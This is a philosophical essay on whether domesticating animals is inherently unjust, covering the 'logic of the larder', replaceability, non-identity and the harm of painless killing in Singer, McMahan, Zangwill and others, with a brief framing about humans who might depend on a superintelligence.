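# Is Domestication Inherently Unjust? Animal Rights Theories and What They Imply for Humans Who Depend on a Superintelligence

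## What domestication is and what would make it inherently unjust

The ethics of domestication, a branch of animal ethics, concerns whether humans may breed and keep animals at all, and if so on what terms. Most public argument about farm animals and pets is about cruelty, such as cages, crowding, neglect and clumsy slaughter. Some philosophers think domestication itself wrongs animals, even without cruelty. Others think that keeping animals on a well-run farm or in a kind household is not unjust. The dispute also bears on how humans might live with a superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If engineers build one, humans may come to live in its care somewhat as dogs live in ours, and an objection to keeping dogs, even contented ones, might then apply to humans too.

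Humans keep domesticated animals on an enormous scale. Farms kill tens of billions of land animals a year, most of them chickens. Humans, livestock and pets make up 94% of the world's mammal biomass, and wild mammals make up the other 6%, according to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025). *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) cites a veterinary charity's 2024 figures of 10.6 million dogs and 10.8 million cats in the United Kingdom, which has 14.4 million children. For the United States, it cites a veterinary association's 2022 estimate of 83 million dogs and 60 million cats.

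### What counts as domestication

Biologists and archaeologists have never agreed on a definition of domestication. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, collected about fifty published definitions and sorted them by what they require, such as benefit to humans, benefit to the other organism, or control of one party by the other. Many definitions centre on control. *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation* (2023) quotes one in which humans take over the reproduction and care of other organisms, across generations, to secure a steady supply of what those organisms provide. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder, in *Core questions in domestication research* (2015), defines domestication as a coevolutionary mutualism, a relationship in which two species shape each other's evolution and both gain, and distinguishes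 it from management and agriculture.

Two recent proposals remove human control from the definition of domestication. Lord and colleagues define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made environment, and they consider a population domestic when it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. Brookshire (2025) reported in *National Geographic* that dogs and bedbugs meet this definition but horses and pigs do not. Horses fail because free-living herds survive without people. Spengler and colleagues propose a broader definition that counts any heritable change resulting from interaction with humans, including changes in garden weeds and birds that visit feeders. Critics have disputed both proposals, and Spengler and Oliveira have replied to them in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*.

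These broad definitions may serve biology well, but they are too broad for ethics because they include cases where nobody wrongs the animals, such as bedbugs living in our mattresses. The moral dispute is about human control of a population's breeding and living conditions over generations, which changes the animals and makes them depend on their keepers. This definition is close to the older ones but deliberately does not require that the animals benefit. Biologists measure the gains of a mutualism in fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants, and a lineage can flourish by that measure while its members live wretchedly. The claim that domestication has been a fair bargain for the animals is a moral one and needs its own argument.

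The broad definitions are useful for ethics because they show that animals can depend on humans without being under their control. By Lord and colleagues' figures, between 76 and 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control, yet those dogs could not sustain their numbers away from human settlements. An objection to dependence itself would therefore apply to an ownerless street dog, while an objection to control mostly would not.

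Taming differs from domestication because it changes only one animal's behaviour, and her young do not inherit the change. *The Australian dingo* (2019) uses the geographer Jared Diamond's example of Asian work elephants, which are tame individuals from wild stock, not members of a separate population that people have bred. Captivity is not enough for domestication either. Lord and colleagues point out that captive populations often need a continual supply of new animals from outside, and that foxes that escape from fur farms can still thrive in the wild.

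The difference matters morally because a captured elephant had a life of her own before people took it from her, and we can compare that life with the one she got. A hen hatched in an incubator never had another life, so if domestication wrongs her, it cannot be by taking away a freedom she once had.

### Four components and one hen

Keeping domesticated animals involves four things that we can judge separately. Breeding determines which animals will exist and with what traits. Custody means having charge of an animal, including housing, feeding, fencing, training and medicating it. Use is getting something from the animal, such as eggs, wool, labour or company. Killing may be for meat, for convenience or out of mercy. All four can occur in one household. Healey and Pepper's list of what a pet owner controls includes where the animal sleeps, what it eats, when it may urinate, whether it reproduces,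 whether it raises its young and whether it is killed.

Suppose a hen lives about as well as any hen kept by humans. She has five companions and a large garden, with a perch and a patch of dry earth, both of which she needs. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) reports that domesticated chickens are less vigilant than their wild relatives but keep a strong drive to perch and to bathe in dust. The hen's keeper shuts her in at night to protect her from foxes, calls a vet when she is ill, eats her eggs, and plans to kill her painlessly when she stops laying.

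People can consistently object to some parts of this arrangement and accept others. One neighbour might object only to the killing, since the hen would have gone on enjoying the garden. Another might accept the killing, because it is painless and comes after good years, but object to the hatchery, which bred her line for output and probably killed her brothers on their first day because males lay no eggs. A third would happily take the hen in as a rescue and keep her behind a fence, but would refuse to buy a chick, because they object to breeding but not to custody.

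Commercial breeding nearly always leads to killing, because a farmer who breeds laying hens and never kills any must feed a growing number of old hens and surplus cockerels. But by definition, domestication requires only breeding and custody. Keepers usually want that control so they can use and kill the animals. A sound argument that killing healthy animals is always wrong would therefore condemn nearly all animal farming, but it would not show that domestication is inherently unjust, because a household could breed hens, keep them, and let every one die of old age.

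### Inherent injustice, and the weight of the past

Domestication is inherently unjust if the practice itself is unjust, however well people treat the animals. An injustice is contingent if better conduct could remove it. For example, a criminal trial that allows the accused no defence is inherently unjust, even if it reaches the right verdict. If the defence lawyer is drunk, the injustice is contingent, because a sober lawyer could remove it. Battery cages are a contingent wrong of domestication. So is breeding dogs with skeletons so deformed that, as Lord and colleagues note, they rarely produce healthy pups without a vet's help. Breeders could stop producing such dogs and still breed others.

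Showing that an injustice is inherent to a practice is harder than it looks, because much depends on how the practice is described. Healey and Pepper object to the power that people hold over pets, and they extend the objection to any future version of pet keeping that has the same relations of power. A defender of pets can answer that a future version might involve less power, which would make the injustice contingent. Healey and Pepper doubt that reform could go that far, so they favour abolishing the institution. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, such as how much power a person must have over a dog to keep it in a city.

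Humans might have done wrong by starting to domesticate animals, and they might do wrong by continuing, but neither claim entails the other. For some species, the archaeological evidence makes the first claim hard to defend. Dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to human settlements, and according to Lord and colleagues, more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Spengler and colleagues think dogs and cats probably began by living near people and feeding on their refuse. Nobody in these cases set out to domesticate anything, so it is difficult to say who did wrong or what the wrong was. An innocent start doesn't excuse what came later, though, and people now raise nearly all chickens to eat them.

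An unjust origin would not settle the present question either. In their book *Zoopolis* (2011), the political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare domesticated animals with the enslaved people whom traders took to America. Bailey (2013), in a review also titled *Zoopolis*, explains that when slavery ended, justice required full citizenship for people who already belonged to the society, not sending them back to Africa. Someone who thinks that domestication began in injustice could likewise conclude that humans owe it to domesticated animals to accept them as members of society rather than let them die out. Bailey acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that freed people wanted families and could say so, while it is hard to determine whether animals have an interest in reproducing.

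Continuing domestication means both caring for the animals already alive and breeding more of them. The dispute is mostly about breeding. Even the rights theorists who would stop all breeding hold, as Bailey describes them, that humans should look after the domesticated animals that exist now.

### Sentience, interests and rights

This matters only if animals can be wronged. The usual starting point is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A sentient animal has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for her. Our hen, for example, has an interest in that patch of dry earth. A right gives her stronger protection than an interest alone. If she has a right to life, nobody may kill her merely because others would gain more from her death than she would lose.

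The philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) did much to start the modern debate, based his argument on interests. He gives an animal's interest the same weight as a similar human interest, but weighs it against everyone else's. Tom Regan instead argued that every "subject of a life" has rights. He meant a conscious individual who wants, remembers and expects things, and who has, in the passage Healey and Pepper quote, "an individual welfare that has importance to us whatever our usefulness to others". This requires somewhat more than sentience. Healey and Pepper think there is good evidence that dogs, cats, chickens, rats, geckos and koi carp qualify, though they allow that some pets may feel pleasure and pain without being able to act on preferences.

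More recent writers have questioned whether rights need such a foundation. In *The Political Turn in Animal Rights*, Milligan (2015) describes an alternative view, that a right requires only an interest strong enough to put other people under a duty. According to Milligan, the political theorists Robert Garner and Alasdair Cochrane think that if we accept this view, Singer and Regan are much closer than readers used to suppose.

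Garner's and Cochrane's writings belong to what Milligan calls the "political turn", a body of work from about 2011 onwards that also includes *Zoopolis*. Earlier writers focused on negative rights, such as the rights not to be killed, confined or hurt. They said much less about positive rights, such as a claim to care or to a place in a community. The newer writers emphasize positive rights and ask what laws and institutions a society that includes animals should have. Milligan grants that the subject was political all along, since Singer took the word "liberation" from the women's and anti-colonial movements. But he argues that earlier writers relied almost entirely on the value of equality, while the newer ones also appeal to liberty and to solidarity within a community.

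The turn also changed what people are judging. Healey and Pepper, for example, explicitly set aside whether a particular owner treats a pet well and ask whether anyone should hold the position of owner. The hen's keeper deserves credit for his kindness, but his kindness doesn't change what the law would let him do to her if he stopped being kind.

### Where the parties stand

Abolitionists, most notably the legal scholar Gary Francione, hold that people should end all use of animals and stop breeding domesticated ones. They would care for the domesticated animals now alive for the rest of their lives. Critics call the demand to stop breeding "extinctionism".

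Co-citizenship theorists follow Donaldson and Kymlicka, who want domesticated animals to be full members of a shared political community, with rights and some duties. People would have to stop farming animals for their products and killing them for food, but the animals would not have to die out. Bailey calls their book *Zoopolis* abolitionist because it would end animals' status as property. This is a looser use of the word, since the book rejects the extinction that Francione accepts.

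Welfarists accept keeping, using and usually killing animals, as long as the animals live well and do not suffer unnecessarily. They would close the battery shed but allow our hen's keeper to keep her and later kill her.

Care ethicists consider particular relationships before rights or total welfare. They ask whether people pay attention to the animals who depend on them and respond to those animals' needs. Most condemn industrial farming, and many condemn all killing for food. They disagree about how much of the rest of domestication a caring person could take part in.

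## Whether being bred into existence benefits an animal

A hatchery hen never had another life to lose, because nobody would have bred her if people had not wanted eggs or meat. Defenders of farming argue that if her life is good, she owes all of it to that demand, and that people who stop buying eggs and meat are not helping hens.

### The pig's interest in bacon

Two British writers made the argument in print in the 1890s, both in reply to vegetarians who appealed to kindness. The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", and that a wholly Jewish world would have no pigs. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie asked whether a world of vegetarians would contain any sheep or cattle that people fed and looked after. Henry Salt, an English campaigner for vegetarianism and animals' rights, quoted both passages in *The Philosopher and the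 Pig* (1896) to attack them, and later named the argument "the logic of the larder".

Stephen concluded that eating pigs is good for pigs, so kindness gives no reason to stop eating them. His argument requires three premises: the animal's life is worth living, meaning that it contains more good than bad; the animal would not have existed without the demand for its meat; and giving someone a life worth living benefits them.

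Henry Salt attacked the third premise in *The Sanctity of Life* (1898). To benefit someone is normally to make them better off than they would otherwise have been, which means comparing two conditions of one individual. Breeding a pig allows no such comparison, because if nobody had bred it, there would be no pig to have a condition. Salt wrote that of non-existence "we can predicate just this–nothing". He was answering the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson, who had spoken of life as something that creatures "accept". Salt objected that accepting requires the option of refusing, which nobody has before they exist, so no animal ever agreed to be killed in return for being given life.

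Salt also thought the argument would excuse almost anything. He cited a House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting on 7 March 1883, in which Sir Herbert Maxwell claimed that a "blue rock", the pigeon that sportsmen used as a target, would rather live and face the guns than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider a blue rock that already existed, not one that had yet to exist. Salt added that fox-hunters claimed to have saved the fox from extinction, that experimenters could weigh a few hours of agony against the gift of a life, and that slave-breeders had always made the same argument. Parents could use it to justify any ill-treatment of their children.

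Stephen's defenders can reply that the argument covers only lives that are good on balance, which rules out the battery cage and the child whose parents torment him daily, but this doesn't rule out enough. Suppose a man gives a dog five happy years and then tortures him for an afternoon. The dog's life may still be clearly good on balance, and the man would not have got him except to torture him. If the gift of life justifies slaughtering a pig, it is hard to see why it would not justify that afternoon of torture.

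### Good for her, but not better for her

Salt's point about comparison is harder to assess, since many people are sincerely glad to have been born. According to Nicolas Delon's *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* (2016), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought such people were comparing their existence with a possible non-existence, and that Stephen had therefore been sensible. Hare even said that he would prefer the life of a trout on a small English farm to that of almost any wild fish, and to no life. Salt accepted that a living person may well prefer having lived, but argued that she makes that judgement from inside a life, so it does not follow that she would have been worse off without one.

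Yet Salt's position faces a difficulty. Most of us think it wrong to breed an animal who will know only pain, and the obvious reason is that her life would be bad for her. We judge this without comparing her life with never having existed. If a bad life can count against creating her without that comparison, it seems that a good life should count in favour.

Modern philosophers have repaired the larder argument by claiming that existence can be good for an animal without being better for her than non-existence. Suppose a hen's whole life has a welfare score of +10, where a score above zero means that the good outweighs the bad. If nobody had bred her, she would have had no score at all. A score of 0 would mean that she had lived a life in which good and bad balanced exactly. So her life can be good for her even though there is no score to compare it with. Delon calls this an absolute, or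 non-comparative, benefit.

The repair explains why the hen's good years matter when we judge the decision to breed her, and it avoids Salt's objection because it involves no claim about a hen before she exists. But an absolute benefit lacks the baseline we use to judge whether surgery makes up for the wound, which it does if the patient ends up better off than she would have been without it. The hen's keeper cannot say that life and slaughter together leave her better off than she would have been, because otherwise she would not have existed. He can compare killing her this week with letting her go on scratching about in the garden, and the second is better for her. Delon leaves open whether an absolute benefit can make up for a harm like death, but thinks that happy animals, if they could weigh the matter, would prefer life to death and would not change their minds on learning why someone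 had bred them.

Derek Parfit's "non-identity problem" (1984) arises when a choice affects both who will exist and how well their lives will go. In one of his examples, a medical programme treats pregnant women so that their children are born without a disability. Another warns women to delay conceiving for a couple of months, so that each has a different child, without the disability. Cancelling the first programme would make particular children worse off, but cancelling the second would not, because the disabled children would not have existed under it and their lives are worth living. Parfit still thought the two programmes equally worthwhile. If he was right, an act can be wrong even though it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

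Animal breeders regularly face such choices. A breeder might have to choose between a fast-growing strain of chicken with weak legs and a slower-growing, sturdier one, where even the weak-legged birds would have lives just worth living. No weak-legged bird could complain that the breeder should have made her sturdy, because the sturdy bird would have been a different individual, but choosing the weak-legged strain still looks wrong.

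This undermines Stephen's defence that the pig has no complaint because it would otherwise never have existed. But Parfit's work also helped the larder argument. One way to explain the wrong is that more happiness makes the world better, whoever enjoys it. Philosophers call this impersonal value, and it seems to make every contented pig count in favour of pig farming. Peter Singer sided with Salt in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* but, according to Delon, changed his mind a few years later under Parfit's influence. Singer could not find a good explanation of why creating a miserable being should be wrong if creating a happy one counts for nothing.

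Other philosophers reject the impersonal view and hold that we ought to make animals happy but have no duty to create happy ones. They avoid Singer's conclusion, but then struggle to explain what is wrong with breeding the weak-legged chickens, or with creating miserable animals. Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. I don't think we need a better theory to assess the larger argument, because its weakest point lies elsewhere.

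### From the gift to the licence

The argument depends on two claims that are easy to confuse: that a life worth living benefits whoever gets it, and that whoever confers this benefit may later harm the recipient in ways that would otherwise be wrong. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in 1982 that separates them. In a society where slavery is legal, a couple who had not planned to have children accept a slaveholder's money to have a child and hand her over. Suppose that her life as a slave, though hard, is worth living. The couple would not have had her without the contract, so she owes her existence to the demand for slaves just as Stephen's pig owes his to the demand for bacon. Almost everyone thinks that both the couple and the slaveholder act wrongly. Drawing on Kant, Kavka explained that the couple use the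 creation of a rational being merely as a means.

The couple can at least appeal to non-identity, since they could not have given this child a free life. The slaveholder cannot, because although the contract required her to be a slave, he could free her tomorrow and she would still exist and be better off.

The same distinction applies to animals. Some harms come with the animal's body, as with the dogs bred to have deformed skeletons. Such a dog could not have existed with a sound skeleton, so the non-identity problem fully applies to him. Slaughter is different because the hen's keeper can let her live on after she stops laying, for the cost of some feed. He may reply that he would never have bought her without planning to kill her, but that plan is his own choice and he can drop it.

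A farmer has a better reply, which is that nobody could afford to breed hens by the million and let them all grow old. The slave trade could have said as much, since slaveholders would not pay for children whom they had to set free. Most defenders of farming will answer that the child has a right to freedom and the hen has no comparable right to life. They may be correct, but then it is the missing right that permits the killing, and the gift of life has dropped out of the justification. If killing a contented hen wrongs her, having bred her doesn't make it acceptable. If it does not wrong her, her good years give people a reason to breed hens when they could have grown beans instead. (Utilitarians who think that a new hen can make up for the loss of the old one have a separate argument, about replaceability.)

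### Zangwill's duty to eat meat

The philosopher Nick Zangwill goes further than Stephen and argues that eating meat is a duty. His argument applies only to animals whose lives are good overall, such as New Zealand sheep grazing outdoors, and not to factory-farmed animals. He guesses that at least about 5% of meat production is benign enough to qualify.

Zangwill argues from history, not from a duty to create as much happiness as possible. He says that humans and sheep have both gained from a practice they have shared for thousands of years, and that past benefits create present duties, much as parents' care for a child creates a duty to look after them in old age. Because the practice includes killing and eating animals, the duty does too. It can lapse where enough other people are eating enough meat, and weightier duties can override it. He thinks it applies even to vegans, because their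 ancestors lived off the practice and they would not exist otherwise. He would excuse only people from cultures that have been vegan for about a thousand years.

Jeff McMahan had already raised two objections to a related view he called benign carnivorism, which defends humane meat by its overall good effects. He pointed out that an animal who does not yet exist has no interest in coming to exist. He also argued that once she exists, she has an interest in staying alive, regardless of how she came to exist.

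Zangwill answers the first by saying that some things are good without being good for anyone. A happy sheep's existence is good in that way, so it doesn't matter that no sheep was waiting for it. He answers the second with a thought experiment in which a sheep can reason and talk for an hour and uses the time to protest against its slaughter. Zangwill would call the sheep a selfish free rider, since it has enjoyed a life that the practice made possible and now wants to avoid what it owes in return. He compares its position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. He thinks the sheep should cooperate, just as people should pay their taxes.

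The comparison fails because all taxpayers suffer if they all defect, whereas all living sheep do better if they all escape slaughter. The later sheep whom farmers would then not breed cannot count as the losers, because they never exist. Zangwill could say that the world is worse without them, but that appeals again to his simple, impersonal good. That good gives the talking sheep no debt, because a debt requires someone who received the benefit. Salt's complaint about "acceptance" also applies to the charge of free riding, which seems much less fair against a sheep who could not decline the benefit than against people who could have.

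The analogy with parents has another problem. A grown child who cares for her mother acts for her mother's sake. Zangwill says that people owe it to the particular sheep to eat it, though he concedes that the killing does not benefit the sheep when it happens. He calls the killing just, as a punishment can be just. But the sheep has committed no crime, and a long tradition is not enough to show that we can owe it to someone to kill them against their interests.

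Zangwill also considers whether his argument would permit people to breed and eat human slaves. He thinks it would not, because human rationality gives people special rights, and he adds that no group of humans owes its existence to such a practice. The second point helps little, because Kavka's child does owe her existence to a practice like this, and we still judge it wrong. His reply therefore depends entirely on the rights. For sheep, the question is again whether they have a right to life, and we cannot settle that by looking at the history of sheep farming.

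### How diets change the number of animals

The impersonal version of the larder argument also depends on a factual claim, that eating animals increases the number of good lives. Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan tested this in 2005 and concluded that many farmed animals probably have lives not worth living, so breeding fewer of them is an improvement. EA Forum's *Logic of the larder*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, applies the point to factory farms. Matheny and Chan also argued that farmed animals with better lives displace a significant number of wild animals.

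They compared the number of farmed animals that a diet supports with the number of wild animals that its farmland displaces. The change in the number of animals alive is F − L × (U − C), where F is the number of farmed animals the diet keeps alive, L is the extra land it needs, and U and C are the numbers of wild animals per hectare on uncultivated land and on farmland.

Whether meat production increases the number of animals alive can depend heavily on the kind of meat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hectare of woodland holds 40 wild birds and mammals and a hectare of farmland holds 15. A steer that needs one hectare of pasture adds one animal and displaces 25, for a net loss of 24. A hectare of grain that feeds 200 chickens at a time adds 200 animals and displaces the same 25, for a net gain of 175. If we also count frogs and lizards, and ploughing the hectare reduces their number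 by 500, the net gain from the chickens becomes a net loss of 325.

Matheny and Chan found this pattern. When they counted only birds and mammals, chicken meat increased the number of animals alive and other meats reduced it. When they included other wild animals, growing grain for livestock reduced the total. This is a problem for Stephen's defenders because chickens are the animals whose numbers farming increases most readily, and most of them live in the intensive sheds where a life worth living is least likely. Cattle on good pasture may well have lives worth living, but each one needs a lot of land.

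A worldwide plant-based diet would cut farmland from 4 billion hectares to 1 billion, according to Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021). How many wild animals would live on the other 3 billion depends on what grew there. Forest produces far more plant matter per hectare than cropland, but temperate grassland produces about as much as cropland, so farmland that reverted to prairie might gain little.

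The calculation also assumes that wild animals have lives worth living. According to the EA Forum, Carl Shulman has pointed out that some animal advocates believe the opposite. If most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, then a vegan diet that frees land for wild animals increases the number of bad lives. This leads to a different version of the larder argument from Stephen's, one that defends meat-eating because it prevents wild animals from existing. Counting heads is also a problem because it gives a frog the same weight as a cow, and insects, if included, outnumber all other animals.

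Matheny and Chan had another reply, which doesn't depend on estimates of frog populations. Even if buying meat added good lives to the world, the same resources could add many more in other ways. Someone who wanted more happy hens to exist could pay for their keep without having them slaughtered.

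## Whether painless killing wrongs an animal that has had a good life

Even if the hen's keeper drops the claim that she owes him her life, he can still say that killing her painlessly does no real harm, because he will buy another hen who will enjoy the garden just as much. Or he can say that a hen makes no plans for next summer, so she loses little by missing it. Many people who would never cage a hen think this way, because they care much more about how an animal lives than about how long.

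### Replaceability

Peter Singer has defended, and repeatedly revised, the idea that animals are replaceable, meaning that a new animal can make up for a dead one, since the first edition of his *Practical Ethics* (1979). On his account in *Taking Life* (Singer 2011), this applies to animals that are conscious but not self-aware. Such an animal feels pleasure and pain but has no idea of itself as a being with a future, so it cannot want to go on living, and a painless death frustrates no such wish. Its death does prevent the pleasure it would have had, but the same amount of pleasure in another animal's life would be just as good. If the keeper creates an animal that would not otherwise have existed, and its life contains at least as much pleasure as the dead one had left, the world is no worse. Killing and replacing the animal is then permissible, unless it has bad side effects such as frightening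 the rest of the flock.

Singer compares the killing with sleep. A merely conscious animal falls asleep expecting nothing and wakes unaware that it existed before. If someone killed it in its sleep and created a similar animal, this would be no different, from the animals' point of view, from one animal sleeping and waking.

Utilitarianism is the theory that we should bring about the greatest balance of good over bad, and the argument works only on one version of it, the total view. On this view, we count the welfare of everyone our choice affects, including beings who will exist only if we create them. On the prior-existence view, we count only those who exist already or will exist whatever we decide. Suppose the hen has 30 units of welfare ahead of her and a replacement would have 30 too. On the total view, killing and replacing her leaves total welfare unchanged. On the prior-existence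 view, the keeper may not count the new hen's 30 units, because her existence depends on his decision, so killing the first hen is a net loss of 30.

Most people seem to favor the hen who already exists. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius, 2008) describes a widespread opinion that lengthening happy lives is better than creating new ones, even when the total welfare is the same. But the prior-existence view gives us no reason, for the animal's own sake, not to breed an animal that will live in agony.

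The total view also has unwelcome implications, and Singer describes several. If creating happy lives is good, we should perhaps remove most humans to make room for a much larger number of small happy animals. And whatever holds for animals must hold for humans at a similar mental level. Singer imagines parents who have each child cloned as a source of organs, with the clone genetically altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily in good care until surgeons painlessly kill them, and the fees pay for the next batch. Anyone who uses replaceability to defend humane meat has to explain what is wrong with this without simply favouring our own species.

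### Singer's changes of mind

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer suggested applying the total view to merely conscious animals and the prior-existence view to self-aware beings. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) notes that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition. By then he was relying on preference utilitarianism, which holds that we should promote the satisfaction of preferences. On this view, a person who wants to live loses something by dying that a merely conscious animal does not.

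The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did not think this would protect people. He asked why new preferences can't replace a dead person's if the aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Singer answered with what he called the debit view, on which creating a preference is like entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it only clears the debt. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this view, creating a new person with satisfied preferences adds nothing that could make up for killing someone who wanted to live.

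But everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied, so on the debit view even a very happy life has slightly negative value overall, and it would be better if nobody were born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer added in the third edition that some things, such as pleasure, are good independently of anyone's preferences, so a happy life could be worth creating.

In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that this repair undoes the defence. If the impersonal good in a new life can outweigh the new person's own frustrated desires, then the impersonal good in enough new lives can also outweigh an existing person's desire to live, which makes people replaceable. Singer could avoid this by holding that no amount of impersonal good outweighs a frustrated preference, but then having children would be wrong.

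Singer has largely accepted the criticism. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) calls the 2011 combination awkward and says McMahan "ably indicates" its difficulties. He explains that he was already losing confidence in preference utilitarianism when the book was due, and that he has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that pleasure is what ultimately matters. He declines to answer his critics in detail, preferring at his age to work on factory farming, climate change and poverty.

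Singer's conversion to hedonism does not help protect people from replacement. As McMahan points out, that depends on whether a utilitarian counts the welfare of beings who exist only because of our choice, and a hedonist has to answer that question too. Singer is now fairly permissive about killing animals, but unsure. He told the New Statesman that eating meat may be permissible if farms give animals good lives and kill them humanely. In a radio interview, WNYC's *Updating Animal Rights*, he said he could refute every defence of factory farming but could not claim to refute every view about killing animals who have lived well.

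### Višak's refusal

Tatjana Višak thinks utilitarians can avoid this difficulty. In *Killing Happy Animals*, she argues that total utilitarianism, but not prior-existence utilitarianism, could justify animal-friendly farming, and that critics are wrong to treat utilitarianism as a single theory. She defends the prior-existence view by arguing that bringing an animal into existence neither benefits nor harms it. If so, the keeper cannot count the new hen's good life as a benefit that offsets the old hen's death.

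The obvious objection to Višak's claim concerns animals bred into lives of agony. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, rejects the claim because a life can surely be bad enough that it would be better not to exist. McMahan also considers the prior-existence view unacceptable, partly because it gives us no reason, apart from effects on others, not to create someone whose life would be wholly bad.

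Višak's defenders can answer that this leaves the theory incomplete but doesn't show that a new hen makes up for a dead one. Most people who think about having children accept that misery counts against creating someone but happiness doesn't count in favour, even though no explanation of this difference is generally accepted.

McMahan himself supplies an argument that helps them. Singer had appealed to Parfit's non-identity problem, but McMahan replies that in Parfit's cases the same number of people exist either way, whereas replacement adds someone who would otherwise not exist. Saving a woman of twenty who will then live to eighty produces sixty years of good life, and so does creating a new person who will live to sixty. Yet hardly anyone thinks we have as much reason to create the new person as to save the woman. If creating someone is a poor substitute for saving someone, it also does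 little to justify killing.

### What a pig loses by dying

Even if a new animal restores the world's total well-being, the dead one has lost something. On the deprivation account, death is bad for whoever dies because it takes away good life they would otherwise have had, and it is worse the more it takes. Epicurus denied that death could be bad for the dead, since they no longer exist to experience it. But we can compare the life a killed hen had with the longer life she would have had, which we could not do for a hen who never existed.

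A loss can harm someone who doesn't know about it and never wanted what she lost. A trustee who spends a baby's inheritance harms the baby, even though she has never heard of money. The account also explains why a vet doesn't harm a hen with an incurable, agonizing illness by killing her painlessly, since the time she loses would have been bad.

Taken alone, though, the deprivation account makes the death of a newborn baby worse than that of a woman of twenty, because the baby loses more years. Many people think the woman's death is worse, since she has plans and attachments and the baby's mind has barely begun to develop. The same reasoning underlies the view that animals without plans lose little by dying.

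McMahan makes this thought more precise with the concept of a time-relative interest, which is the stake an individual has now in something that would happen to it later. This interest is stronger when the future benefit would be greater when it came, and when the individual now has stronger psychological connections to its later self. Memories, intentions and lasting character traits connect a person to her later self. A pig has fewer of these connections, so we should discount the good in its future.

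Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a pig at about six months old, when it would otherwise have lived twelve more good years, each worth 10 units of welfare. Without a discount, the pig loses 120 units. If we discount its future by 50%, its interest in living on is worth 60 units, and at 90% it is worth 12. These discounts are illustrative. McMahan gives no figures, and a realistic discount would probably be small for next week and much larger for the tenth year.

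To see what the discounts mean for a diner, suppose that the pig provides 300 meals and divide its interest among them.

| Discount | Pig's interest in living on | Good pig life at stake per meal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 units | about 15 days |
| 50% | 60 units | about 7 days |
| 90% | 12 units | about a day and a half |

Even with the heavier discount, then, the diner has to value each pork dinner above a day and a half of a contented pig's life. The fair measure of his gain is only the extra pleasure of eating pork instead of beans, which lasts a few minutes.

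The discount matters more if we weigh the pig's interest against the lives of the pigs that replace it. If each replacement dies at six months, its life is worth only 5 units, so it takes 24 of them, one after another, to supply the 120 that the original pig would have had. On the total view, they fully make up for its death. McMahan thinks we have a reason to create happy beings, but a weaker one than our reason to satisfy the interest of a being who exists. Suppose, again only for illustration, that good in new lives counts for a quarter as much, so the 24 pigs count for 30. The original pig's interest outweighs this if it counts for 120 or 60, but not if the discount reduces it to 12. Even this comparison favors the farmer, because it leaves out each new pig's interest in not dying at six months. Whether a pig is replaceable may therefore depend on a discount that nobody knows how to measure.

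How we treat sick pets gives a rough clue to how much an animal's future pleasures count. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, points out that we put pets through painful treatment to save their lives. If their future pleasures hardly counted, it would be kinder to kill them painlessly before the pain began. Suppose an owner is right to put a young dog through treatment bad enough to cancel out one good year so that it can have twelve more. If the pain is soon enough to count almost in full, each later year must count for at least a twelfth of its full value, so the discount on future pleasures can be no more than about 92%. Some owners may be keeping the dog alive for their own sake, in which case their choices are weaker evidence about the dog's interests.

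Farm animals may not live wholly in the present. The philosopher Lori Gruen, replying to Singer, observed that hens gather nesting material and choose where to build, and that a cow walks to another part of the pasture because the grass there is greener. If someone painlessly kills the cow on the way, her desire goes unsatisfied, though she has no concept of death. But such desires might last only minutes, and a careful farmer could wait until the cow had eaten and fallen asleep. Gruen has shown that many animals are not "merely conscious" in Singer's sense, but an animal whose desires extend only minutes ahead may still have a much weaker interest than a person in being alive years from now.

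### Animals engineered to die young

In his 2008 essay, McMahan agrees with defenders of benign carnivorism that the animals' loss should be discounted, and even that the practice as a whole is good for them, but he denies that this gives anyone permission to kill them. He thinks one animal's interest in continuing to live clearly outweighs the slightly greater pleasure that twenty people would each get from one meal.

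McMahan argues that someone who creates a vulnerable and dependent animal for his own purposes takes on a duty to look after it. A farmer therefore can't justify killing his pigs painlessly by saying that this is kinder than releasing them to starve. McMahan also argues that we have to judge each act by the reasons that apply when someone does it, so the farmer can't defend the killing by asking us to judge the whole practice, including the good years. He compares this defense to nuclear deterrence. Threatening to retaliate might be justified if it is likely to prevent an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, it does not follow that the attacked country may kill millions of people to no purpose.

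That reply suggests a way around the objection. Suppose scientists could breed animals whose genes made them drop dead in good health at the age when their meat tastes best. Farmers would raise them in comfort and collect the bodies. Nobody would kill the animals or shorten their lives, since they could not have lived longer. McMahan assumes there is no antidote, since withholding one would again deprive the animals of years they could have had. He finds it hard to see what would be wrong with this practice.

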